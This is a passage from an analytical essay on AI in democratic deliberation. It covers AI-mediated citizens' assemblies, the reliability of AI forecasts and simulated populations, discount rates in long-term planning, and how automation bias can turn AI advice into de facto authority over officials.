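The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, income and other characteristics. They met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of them. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit stayed the same. There were no expert witnesses and nobody checked facts, so this tested only one stage of an assembly.

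### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent field trial took place in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, where Warren County used Polis to ask residents what they wanted the area to be like in 2050. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered* reports 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days in early 2025. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* puts turnout at about one resident in ten. Sensemaker, a Google tool that runs on Gemini models, then sorted 3,940 ideas by theme and measured support for each. This took minutes, while staff would have needed days or weeks. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), the resulting report had 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

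A participation rate of one in ten is remarkable for a planning exercise, but the trial was weaker on Fishkin's other two goals. Anyone could join, so the participants were not a representative sample. The average participant cast about 131 votes, equal to only 3% of the number of ideas, and participants could not reply to each other's arguments. Many of the popular ideas, such as better roads and more arts venues, were also uncontroversial. The trial is good evidence that the tools can handle a large consultation, but it did not test them on a bitter dispute.

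Several experiments have tried AI in live conversations between people. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports one in which 414 participants, in groups of three, had to find the best of several candidates by sharing what they knew. Some groups had no help, some had an AI that assisted members individually, and others had an AI that facilitated the whole group. The whole-group facilitator was best at bringing out the information, but only half of its groups had at least two members who ended up knowing all the best candidate's outstanding qualities.

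In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities. They were about as satisfied, and felt about as well heard, with an AI facilitator as without one. Dividing a donation is a friendly task, so a facilitator may have had little to improve.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports the most encouraging experiment, in which 1,173 Americans held discussions in 391 small groups. Beforehand, some talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them, while others reflected alone or not at all. Researchers scored the conversations on a standard index of how well people justify their claims and respect counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had not reflected. If scores follow a bell curve,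 the average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the groups without reflection. The gain over people who reflected alone was 0.27 standard deviations, and the benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. Participants also reported more empathy for those who held other views. The effect is modest, but the tool was simple and left the discussion itself to people.

These benefits depend on people agreeing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. People sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. An AI-mediated assembly on AI could therefore lose many of the sceptics whose objections it most needs to hear, unless it offered them a human facilitator.

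### Across languages and countries

A global assembly would need AI to work across languages, and there is much less evidence on this. The Habermas Machine experiments used British participants and British issues. Tessler and colleagues see no reason why the results should be specific to Britain, but they had no data from elsewhere.

A randomised experiment with participants from the United States and Latin America gives some reason for doubt. Talking through issues with a chatbot increased Americans' empathy for people from the other culture, but did not increase that of Latin Americans, who found its replies culturally inaccurate. The researchers had told the model to represent cultural perspectives in participants' own languages.

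Summaries can have a similar weakness. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI tools often adopt the framing of whichever language most contributors used. He imagines a consultation on health care with 15,000 responses in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many Spanish speakers write about care for undocumented residents, but their concern is filed under "access and affordability" in the summary. Officials who read it do not learn what the Spanish speakers wanted, even though every response was counted.

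Human translators made comparable mistakes in the 2021 global assembly. AI translation may well be better, and would be far cheaper. But a bad human translator distorts the words of one or two members, while a bias in a shared model affects everyone who speaks the same language. Organisers could catch some of this bias by translating the summary back and asking speakers of each language what is missing.

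### Is agreement the same as deliberation?

The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog, that people who only exchange text with a machine are not deliberating. Deliberation builds trust, respect and empathy through contact with opponents, and the 2024 experiments measured none of these. The machine might find wording that everyone can accept while leaving the conflict unresolved. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly objects that the design overvalues agreement, makes participation private and reduces people to writing and rating opinions.

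Some critics also think the Habermas Machine has the wrong name. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by a scholar named Volpe that Habermas did not regard consensus as the goal of deliberation. On this reading, people need some agreement, for example about what counts as a reason, before they can argue properly, and they may still disagree at the end.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair record without sharing every view in it. They accept that their method loses the relationships people form in person. Their reply is reasonable if the statement is a starting point for a meeting, but less so if an official treats it as the public's decision. In Revel's experiment, the AI prepared people for a conversation with each other and empathy increased, which suggests a way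 to use AI without losing those relationships.

A related worry is that a machine trained to win endorsement will learn to be vague. Everyone by the river could agree that the company should act "responsibly". Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure vagueness by asking a range of people whether a rule allows particular cases. If a share *x* of their verdicts say that it does, the disagreement score for that case is

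4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

This is 1 when the verdicts split evenly and 0 when they are unanimous. If 90% say yes, it is 0.36. The rule's ambiguity is the average over many cases.

Dong and colleagues used simulated judges to score statements from two large public discussions. They found no link between vagueness and breadth of support, though they had expected vaguer statements to attract broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method is new, and one of the discussions was on Polis, where participants write the statements. A system that drafts and selects statements for endorsement might still tend towards vague ones, especially when a thousand people have to be satisfied instead of five.

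### Does the machine seem more objective than it is?

In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised the possibility that people endorse a statement because they think a computer has no agenda of its own. According to MINT's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of choices such as how the designers tuned the models and combined the rankings. In the toy election, somebody had to choose between two defensible rules. Choosing the draft with the most first places would have given a tie, while comparing pairs gave B.

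Participants in the 2024 experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, so believing it was neutral could have influenced them. Tessler and colleagues checked for political slant and found no significant link between the direction the machine's statements leaned and the direction opinions moved. This is evidence against a large bias, but the analysis covered only nine questions and could have missed a small one. It also didn't address whether people trusted the statements too much.

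Researchers could test how an AI label affects people's ratings by showing everyone the same statements and telling a random half that a person wrote them and the other half that an AI did. The German study suggests that the label would put some people off. In the same project, sceptics could stay away while the people who remain trust the AI too readily.

### Minority views and strategic inputs

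The Habermas Machine represented minority opinions fairly well. Tessler and colleagues estimated how closely each statement matched the opinions on either side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. That weight rose to 36% after the round of criticism, in which people in the minority could point out what the first draft had left out. Even so, majorities grew more often than minorities, in about 30% of rounds compared with 20 to 26%.

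Nobody can read and criticise everything in a very large consultation. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which raise the plan's effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary may omit them or cover them only under a general heading. Checking all 10,000 by hand would defeat the purpose of using AI, but organisers could check a small random sample. A sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 200, and its writer could then say whether the summary reflects it. Organisers could easily dismiss one complaint as a slip, so they would need a rule that any serious omission leads to a wider search.

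Larger groups could also work in stages. A thousand people could sit at 100 tables of ten, with an AI drafting one statement for each table, then one for each group of ten tables, then one for everybody. Participants could check the statements at each stage, but the views of small minorities might still be lost, as they can be in nested councils.

Some participants will try to manipulate the result. In the toy election, the townsperson wants A and can see that B is likely to win. The townsperson can make the machine predict the ranking A, C, B by writing an opinion that sounds hostile to any compromise. C now beats B by 2–1, B beats A, and A beats C. B's clear win becomes a three-way tie, which gives A a chance. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested this kind of weakness by making 6,020 variations on 301 policy questions from a British experiment, and found that strategically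 written opinions can distort the AI's consensus statements.

Ordinary votes are open to similar tricks. Keeping opinions private makes them harder, because the townsperson would not normally know what the others had written. The risk is greater on an open platform, where a campaign can tell thousands of supporters what to write. Gelauff excluded two of his 271 conversations because of concerns about the integrity of the votes, but he would not have detected manipulation that looked like normal voting. Recruiting people by lottery would stop a campaign from flooding the process, but it would sacrifice mass participation, one of the three goals in the trilemma.

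### Who owns the tools and who has to listen

Palomo Hernández and Alvaro Oleart make a broader objection in the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation* summarises it, treating democracy's problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them and weakens the organisations that connect citizens to power. Trade unions, parties and social movements can put pressure on a company in a way that a thousand individuals typing opinions into a website cannot, even if those opinions are summarised very well. Google owns Sensemaker and the developer of the Habermas Machine, which strengthens Chowdhury's case for public ownership.

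Weinberg shares the concern about ownership. A few private firms control most of the infrastructure, and AI tools for public deliberation have no international standard, although election technology does have international norms. He wants public money for open-source tools, independent tests of whether summaries preserve rare views, and staff in public bodies who can audit the tools. This is already partly feasible, since Polis is open source and organisers can run it on their own computers, and DeepMind has published the Habermas Machine's code and data.

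Public ownership would not settle who sets the agenda, which is as much a problem here as in the global assemblies. In the 2024 experiments, a language model generated most of the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants given a question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, could not replace it with one of their own.

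The objection is persuasive against using these tools as a substitute for political organisation, but weaker against using them inside organisations that already have some power. For example, a union with members in forty countries could use AI mediation to work out a common position on translation software, then bargain with the company as usual.

### AI as a source of information

People also need facts before they can deliberate, and many will ask a chatbot for them. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part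 of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

If each answer has a 14% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, someone who asks five questions has a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Anyone could look up the answers to these questions on an official site, but answers about how a data centre will affect a river are harder to check.

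Better design can reduce the problem. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports a voter-information chatbot that improved answers to complex questions by 18%. Organisers of an assembly could restrict a chatbot to documents that experts from opposing sides had approved, and have it show the passage behind each answer. Providing more than one source would also help, because participants who have read different things may notice each other's mistakes. If they all ask the same model, they may share the same mistake and take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

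## AI that models long-term consequences

People deliberating about the data centre will want to know how it affects the river today, what it will have done to the valley by 2060, and whether a different rule would have worked better. Zanganehpour would let them test rules in a simulated world, and Chowdhury would have them compare policies across several plausible futures. AI is much better at some of these tasks than at others.

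| Task | Example by the river | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an event | Will the company apply for a second site by 2028? | Statistics, or a language model that reads the news |
| Simulate a system under different policies | What happens to electricity bills if the company pays for its own power lines? | Equations, or a population of AI agents |
| Explore many scenarios | In which futures does the river run short? | Thousands of runs with different assumptions |
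| Rank outcomes by value | Are 200 jobs worth a smaller trout population? | Weights that somebody chooses |

People can eventually check a prediction against what happens, but they can't fully test a simulation this way because they see only the results of the policy they chose. Exploring scenarios identifies what could happen but not how likely it is, and ranking options depends on what people care about. A chatbot asked whether the town should approve the site may predict, simulate, explore scenarios and rank options in one paragraph, so readers can't easily tell the forecast from the preference.

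### Early models of whole societies

The most famous long-range model is World3, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business leaders. Donella Meadows and three colleagues published its results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*. World3 tracks population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. At each step the program calculates, for example, how much industry grows, how much of the remaining resources it uses, and how scarcity then raises costs and leaves less to invest. The next step starts from these results. When the team assumed no major change in policy, growth in the model exceeded what the planet could support, and industrial output, food and population fell during the twenty-first century.

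Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four World3 scenarios with observed data. In the two that fitted best, growth in welfare, food and industry stops within about a decade, but only one of them ends in collapse. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's parameters to match the data better. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most variables peak higher and a few years later.

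This is weaker confirmation than it sounds. The scenarios differed little until about 2020, so a good fit up to then can't show which is right. Nebel and colleagues also kept the basic structure that produces the overshoot. *Understanding Global Systems Today*, an earlier calibration of the model, notes that researchers cannot easily check its assumptions about resources and persistent pollution against available data. Because these quantities cause the collapse in World3, the evidence supports the model's account of growth much better than its account of decline.

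From 1971 the British management theorist Stafford Beer helped Chile's socialist government design Project Cybersyn, which was meant to bring modelling into daily administration. State factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and software flagged unusual changes. A simulator was supposed to show ministers how their policies would affect the economy over several years. The most useful part of the project was the quick information it gave officials about current conditions. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to direct the trucks still running. The simulator never guided policy, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

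En-ROADS, a free climate simulator from MIT and the non-profit Climate Interactive, is better suited to an assembly. Users move sliders for policies such as a carbon price and see the estimated temperature in 2100 within seconds. They can learn which policies have large effects, but the simulator can't predict whether governments will adopt them, and users must still judge how much a cooler planet is worth.

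### AI against expert forecasters

AI's best record is in predicting single events. One of the strongest systems, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

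AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

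Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores below for a team of the best AI systems. A score of zero would mean that the team and the professionals did equally well.

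| Tournament | AI team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. But the questions resolve quickly. A typical one from Metaculus in the spring asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The best AI systems now roughly match the best people at forecasting the next few months, but this is little evidence of how well they can forecast as far ahead as 2060.

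### Simulated people

Modellers can also simulate the people a policy would affect. They give a language model many personal profiles, ask how each person would respond to a policy, then change the policy and ask again. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, describes a simulation of New York City with 8.4 million agents. The simulation's builders checked the agents' overall behaviour against census and labour statistics. Modellers can use such simulations to try policies that no city has adopted, but the agents may have the language model's biases instead of New Yorkers' habits.

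AI agents' accuracy at predicting individuals' answers varies widely between studies. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced people's answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies of agents that were given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Their answers to new questions correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average, where 1 would be perfect. The new questions were more varied than those in a standard survey, and included attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. A question about an untried policy is probably more like these than like a standard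 survey question.

A council would mostly want to know how a policy changes people's behaviour. In an early study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's simulated effects and the real effects in 70 American survey experiments. But predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If a model predicts effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and the real ones are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the real effect.

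*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that language models can give realistic answers and still misjudge the effects of an intervention. Li and Ji used three models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in experiments on climate attitudes. The models predicted individuals' answers nearly as accurately as simple regressions did, but misjudged the experiments' effects by about nine percentage points, twice the regressions' error. They did worst on people's actions. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action among the real participants (0.11), but one model made the correlation much stronger (0.39).

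The three models were small and already old. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked newer models to forecast effects directly from researchers' published plans. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations on 862 results from 21 papers released after its training data ended, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast. Most of the models were also well calibrated, with the true result falling inside their 80% ranges about 80% of the time.

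Better models and a more direct question probably both contributed to the improvement. Vivalt's results are encouraging for a council choosing between, for example, two retraining schemes for translators. They are less relevant to a worldwide rule, because nearly all the studies were randomised trials of particular programmes, and the results of carefully planned trials may be the easiest to forecast.

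Many simulations have not been tested this way. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites a review in which 15 of 35 studies of simulated agents relied only on subjective judgements of the agents' realism. It also cites evidence that groups of these agents drift towards consensus, so a council could underestimate how bitterly real people would disagree over a policy.

### Worlds that researchers can replay

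Researchers can't rerun real history to see what would have happened under another policy. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models forecast events in a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic simulator. They paused each simulated world, gave the models a report on it, and ran it forward about 1,000 times with different random events. If a disaster struck in 15 of 1,000 runs, its true probability was about 1.5%.

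That was the average true probability of the rare events in the city game, but the models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%. In the strategy game, on questions about moderately likely events, no model beat a simple average taken from other games. When the researchers revealed a new fact, the models usually changed their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. They did better on vaccination, where all 23 models with complete results beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine.

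Lee and colleagues chose the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the same models might do better with more reasoning. More capable models also tended to score better. Still, a model that overstates rare disasters could lead a cautious council to refuse nearly everything.

### Why decades are harder than days

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its AI forecasts cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. Forecasters can check each forecast within days, so they can test a model many times in one season and then improve it, whereas fifty-year forecasts would allow only two separate tests in a century.

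Even those tests may not produce a score. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge. Others are hard to check because the information is unavailable or nobody reliably measures it any more.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report a rare test of long-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chances that certain countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the length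 of the forecast two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

Forecasting 25 years ahead is therefore not always hopeless. But there were fewer than fifty forecasters, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas AI capability has changed quickly. A 2022 tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity and the progress of technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

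The tournament also undermines the case for choosing advisers about the distant future by their past accuracy. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views of the risks by 2100.

Long forecasts also accumulate errors when they depend on a chain of events. Suppose a forecast for the valley in 2060 has ten steps: the site opens, demand for the model lasts, the company keeps its promise to hire locally, and so on. If each step is 90% likely to be right and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

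0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A forecast whose steps each sound reliable is then wrong on at least one of them about two times in three. The steps may not be independent, though. If they all depend on continuing demand for AI, they could succeed or fail together, and the chance of getting all ten right could be as high as 90%. The valley might also reach the same outcome by another route, so that outcome may be more likely than the 35% chance of this exact sequence.

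### Planning without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, experts can't agree on the chance of each step, so multiplying probabilities is little help. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed an alternative called robust decision-making. It looks for a policy that does acceptably well in many futures, even if it is not the best in the most likely one:

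1. People list their goals, the policies they could choose and the things they can't predict.
2. A computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures that combine different assumptions.
3. Analysts find the conditions that make a policy fail.
4. People revise the policy, perhaps adding a trigger for changing course, and test it again.

RAND researchers applied the method to a 2012 US government study of the Colorado River, looking for the combinations of low flow and drought that would leave users short of water.

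The next table is a toy version for the invented site, with three designs and three futures. The middle columns give each design's net benefit to the valley in millions of dollars. Regret is the gap between a design's result in a given future and the best result any design achieves in that future.

| Design | River stays full | River falls by a third | Site closes early | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
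| Cooling with river water | 100 | −60 | −20 | 120 |
| Cooling with air | 70 | 60 | −40 | 50 |
| Smaller site, reviewed after ten years | 60 | 45 | 10 | 40 |

If people were 80% sure that the river would stay full and gave the other futures 10% each, river cooling would have the highest average benefit, at 72, compared with 58 for air cooling and about 54 for the smaller site. If they can't agree on the odds, they may prefer the smaller site because its largest regret is the lowest. Choosing it is still a value judgement, because it puts avoiding a bad mistake above the chance of a larger gain.

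The method can only test the futures that somebody includes. Language models could help an assembly think of more, and *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) supports this use by arguing that simulations should help people explore as well as predict. But Lee and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate how far outcomes can go. In the strategy game's longest forecasts, models estimated levels that outcomes would have only a 25% chance of exceeding, but outcomes exceeded them about 56% of the time. An assembly should therefore add some extreme futures of its own.

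### The discount rate as a value judgement

Suppose a model predicts that a policy will cause $1 trillion of harm in 100 years. To compare this with costs today, economists usually discount it, which works like compound interest in reverse:

value today = future harm ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

A harm of $1 trillion that occurs 100 years from now counts as about $370 billion today at an annual discount rate of 1%, and as $7.6 billion at 5%. If a government weighs the cost of prevention against this discounted value, it would accept nearly fifty times as much cost at the lower rate to prevent the same harm.

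The rate is partly a forecast and partly a moral choice. A standard formula, which goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the forecast growth rate of people's consumption. *δ* is how much less someone's well-being counts for each year further in the future, and *η* reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people. Evidence about behaviour can inform the choice of *δ* and *η*, but it can't show how much we ought to care about people born in 2126.

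In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set *δ* at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and *η* at 1. With growth of 1.3% a year, the discount rate is 1.4%, and the trillion dollars counts as about $250 billion. The American economist William Nordhaus preferred a *δ* of 1.5% and an *η* of 2. The same growth forecast gives a rate of 4.1% and a value of about $18 billion, so two people who agree on everything that will happen can still disagree fourteenfold about how much to spend.

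### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can alter people's behaviour. Suppose 10% of the householders beside the site would sell their homes without a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast frightens another 0.5% of the householders into selling. If the council's model predicts 10%, then 15% will sell. If it predicts 20%, then 20% will sell, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. The second forecast is accurate, but it doubles the number of people who would have sold without one.

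A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. If a model predicts that the river will run short and the council refuses the permit, the river may stay full. Critics could then call the forecast a mistake, although it may have worked as intended. *The Limits to Growth* was also meant to prompt people to act on its warnings.

Councils can reduce the confusion by asking for a separate forecast for each option, such as "if we approve" and "if we refuse". They could later score only the forecast for the option they chose. They could also seal sensitive forecasts until after the decision, but this would hide them from the public, who are supposed to be deliberating.

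### What a model could tell the councils

| Question | What AI could offer | When anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| How much will the site warm the river next summer? | A fairly precise estimate, given good measurements | Within a year |
| Will retraining help translators who lose clients? | A useful estimate of the average effect | After a trial |
| How much work will translators lose in five years? | A probability for each range, with large errors possible | In five years |
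| Will the river have enough water in 2060? | The conditions under which it would run short | Mostly too late to change the decision |
| Are the jobs worth the harm to the trout? | The consequences of different weights | Never, because it is a value judgement |

For the first question, a physical model of the river would probably do better than a language model, but the language model could be used to explain the results to residents.

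The company might offer to answer all five questions with its own AI, but it would profit from optimistic answers to most of them. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation or without accountability, and that simulations of marginalised groups are not neutral technical outputs. This could mean letting the translators abroad correct the profiles that represent them before a council uses the results.

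Rival models would also help. The company, the town and an environmental group could each commission one, and a council could concentrate on where the models' predictions differ. But models built on the same language model may share its mistakes, and adding weak models can make a combined forecast worse. In the Metaculus summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far below the best ten.

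Each modeller should publish its data, its assumptions and the list of futures it tested, so that opponents can change an assumption and run the model again. It should also show results at several discount rates, because if it uses only one, the person who chooses that rate may decide the question before the assembly meets.

Modellers would have a reason to be honest if their forecasts were scored later. Before the vote, each could register forecasts for the river's temperature after one summer, local jobs after two years and electricity bills after five. Bad scores would expose some of a model's faults early, though good scores would not guarantee that it is right about 2060. The council could also write a condition into the permit requiring the company to run fewer computers if the river became warmer than the company's model had forecast, until the water cooled.

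## When AI advice becomes authority

AI can gain power over decisions without anyone appointing it to rule. For example, a permit might require a company to run fewer computers whenever a river is warmer than an AI model forecast. People wrote that condition, but it gives the forecast legal force. How much power the AI has depends mostly on what officials must do when they disagree with it.

### Four rungs from advice to rule

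Suppose an AI system calculates each week how much water the data centre may take from the river. The council could give the system's answer one of four kinds of status.

| Rung | What officials must do | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing, since they may ignore it | Last week's limit stays |
| Advice that must be answered | Follow it or publish reasons for refusing | Last week's limit stays, but they have broken a duty |
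| Default that officials may override | Nothing, unless they disagree | The AI's limit takes effect |
| Binding decision | Carry it out | The AI's limit takes effect, and no official may change it |

Advice from the Welsh commissioner for future generations is on the second rung. The largest step is from the second rung to the third, because from the third rung up, the AI's answer takes effect whenever people are busy, absent or unsure.

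AI advice can gain authority in a council without any change to the rules. Suppose an official has 160 working hours a month for 400 cases, or 24 minutes each. Agreeing with the AI takes a minute, but writing up a disagreement takes three hours, enough time for seven other cases. The duty to give reasons was meant to keep the official in charge, but disagreeing takes so long that the advice becomes the default. If managers then cut staff because reviews go so quickly, there may be nobody left who could decide the cases without the AI. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that people "rubber stamp" a computer's decisions when they lack the time, context or skills to judge a case themselves.

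### How readily people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested an extreme form of it, in which people adopt an AI's answer in place of their own reasoning. Dolan (2026) describes their three experiments in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. In the first, 440 people tried seven logic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. People who opened the chat followed its correct answers over 90% of the time and its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

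People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. With a chatbot, they got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Access to it also raised their confidence, even though it was wrong about half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). On these figures, the chatbot would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time:

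0.375 × 71 + 0.625 × 31 = 46

Deferring to a mediocre adviser can therefore improve people's answers, at least on puzzles chosen to trick them. This makes the habit hard to break, because it often seems sensible.

In the third experiment, paying people 20 cents for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%. Most officials get neither that kind of bonus nor immediate feedback. An official who approves a bad water limit may not find out for years, and may never learn whether a different limit would have been better.

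People deferred much less in other settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 80%, which covers only people who had chosen to ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, like the official with 24 minutes per case.

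Human reviewers can also fail to correct an AI's mistakes. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) had staff from banks and personnel departments in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. The staff were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In a grading experiment that PsyPost reports, teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly low mark when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. They corrected unfairly high marks equally well from either source. If officials behave like these teachers, the AI errors they are most likely to leave uncorrected are those that harm the people being assessed.

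A careful reader can still catch an AI's mistake before it causes harm. One interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), which examines AI in British public services, recalled a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and saw that it described something completely different. If she had not read it, her client might have received the wrong care plan.

Fear of blame gives officials another reason to follow an algorithm's advice. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to grant lenient bail in borderline cases, perhaps because they expected to share the blame if the defendant reoffended. But survey experiments on three representative American samples found no sign that the public blames judges more for overriding an algorithm. Officials may fear a penalty that voters would not impose, although their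 superiors still might.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests monitoring how often each official overrides the AI, since an official who never does is probably not reviewing its recommendations. The rate alone can mislead, because a very good system would need few overrides. A better test would be to add deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, make sure they can't take effect, and count how many the officials catch.

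### The case for letting AI decide

If officials follow the AI almost every time, giving it formal authority would at least make the rules match the practice. It might also produce better decisions. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions on permits, and an official overrides it 100 times. If 30 of those overrides correct a mistake, the other 70 create new ones, and errors rise from 50 to 90. Overriding reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are correct, which becomes harder to achieve as the AI improves.

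Another argument is impartiality. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI can be free of the relationships and personal interests that draw people into corruption, though its training may make it biased. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, says deferring to AI can be useful because an official who follows a consistent rule has less room to favour friends. It also warns that officials can use "the computer says no" as an excuse for abuse.

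The philosopher Joseph Raz, who did not have AI in mind, argued that an authority is legitimate over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its directives than by relying on your own judgement. For example, a farmer upstream of the town has good reason not to leave the people downstream short of water, but can't tell in a dry week how much is safe to take. A system that reads every gauge on the river can tell. By obeying the system's limit, the farmer and everyone else along the river do what they already had reason to do. On Raz's account, the directive should also replace the farmer's own calculation, because averaging the two would bring back the errors that made the directive useful.

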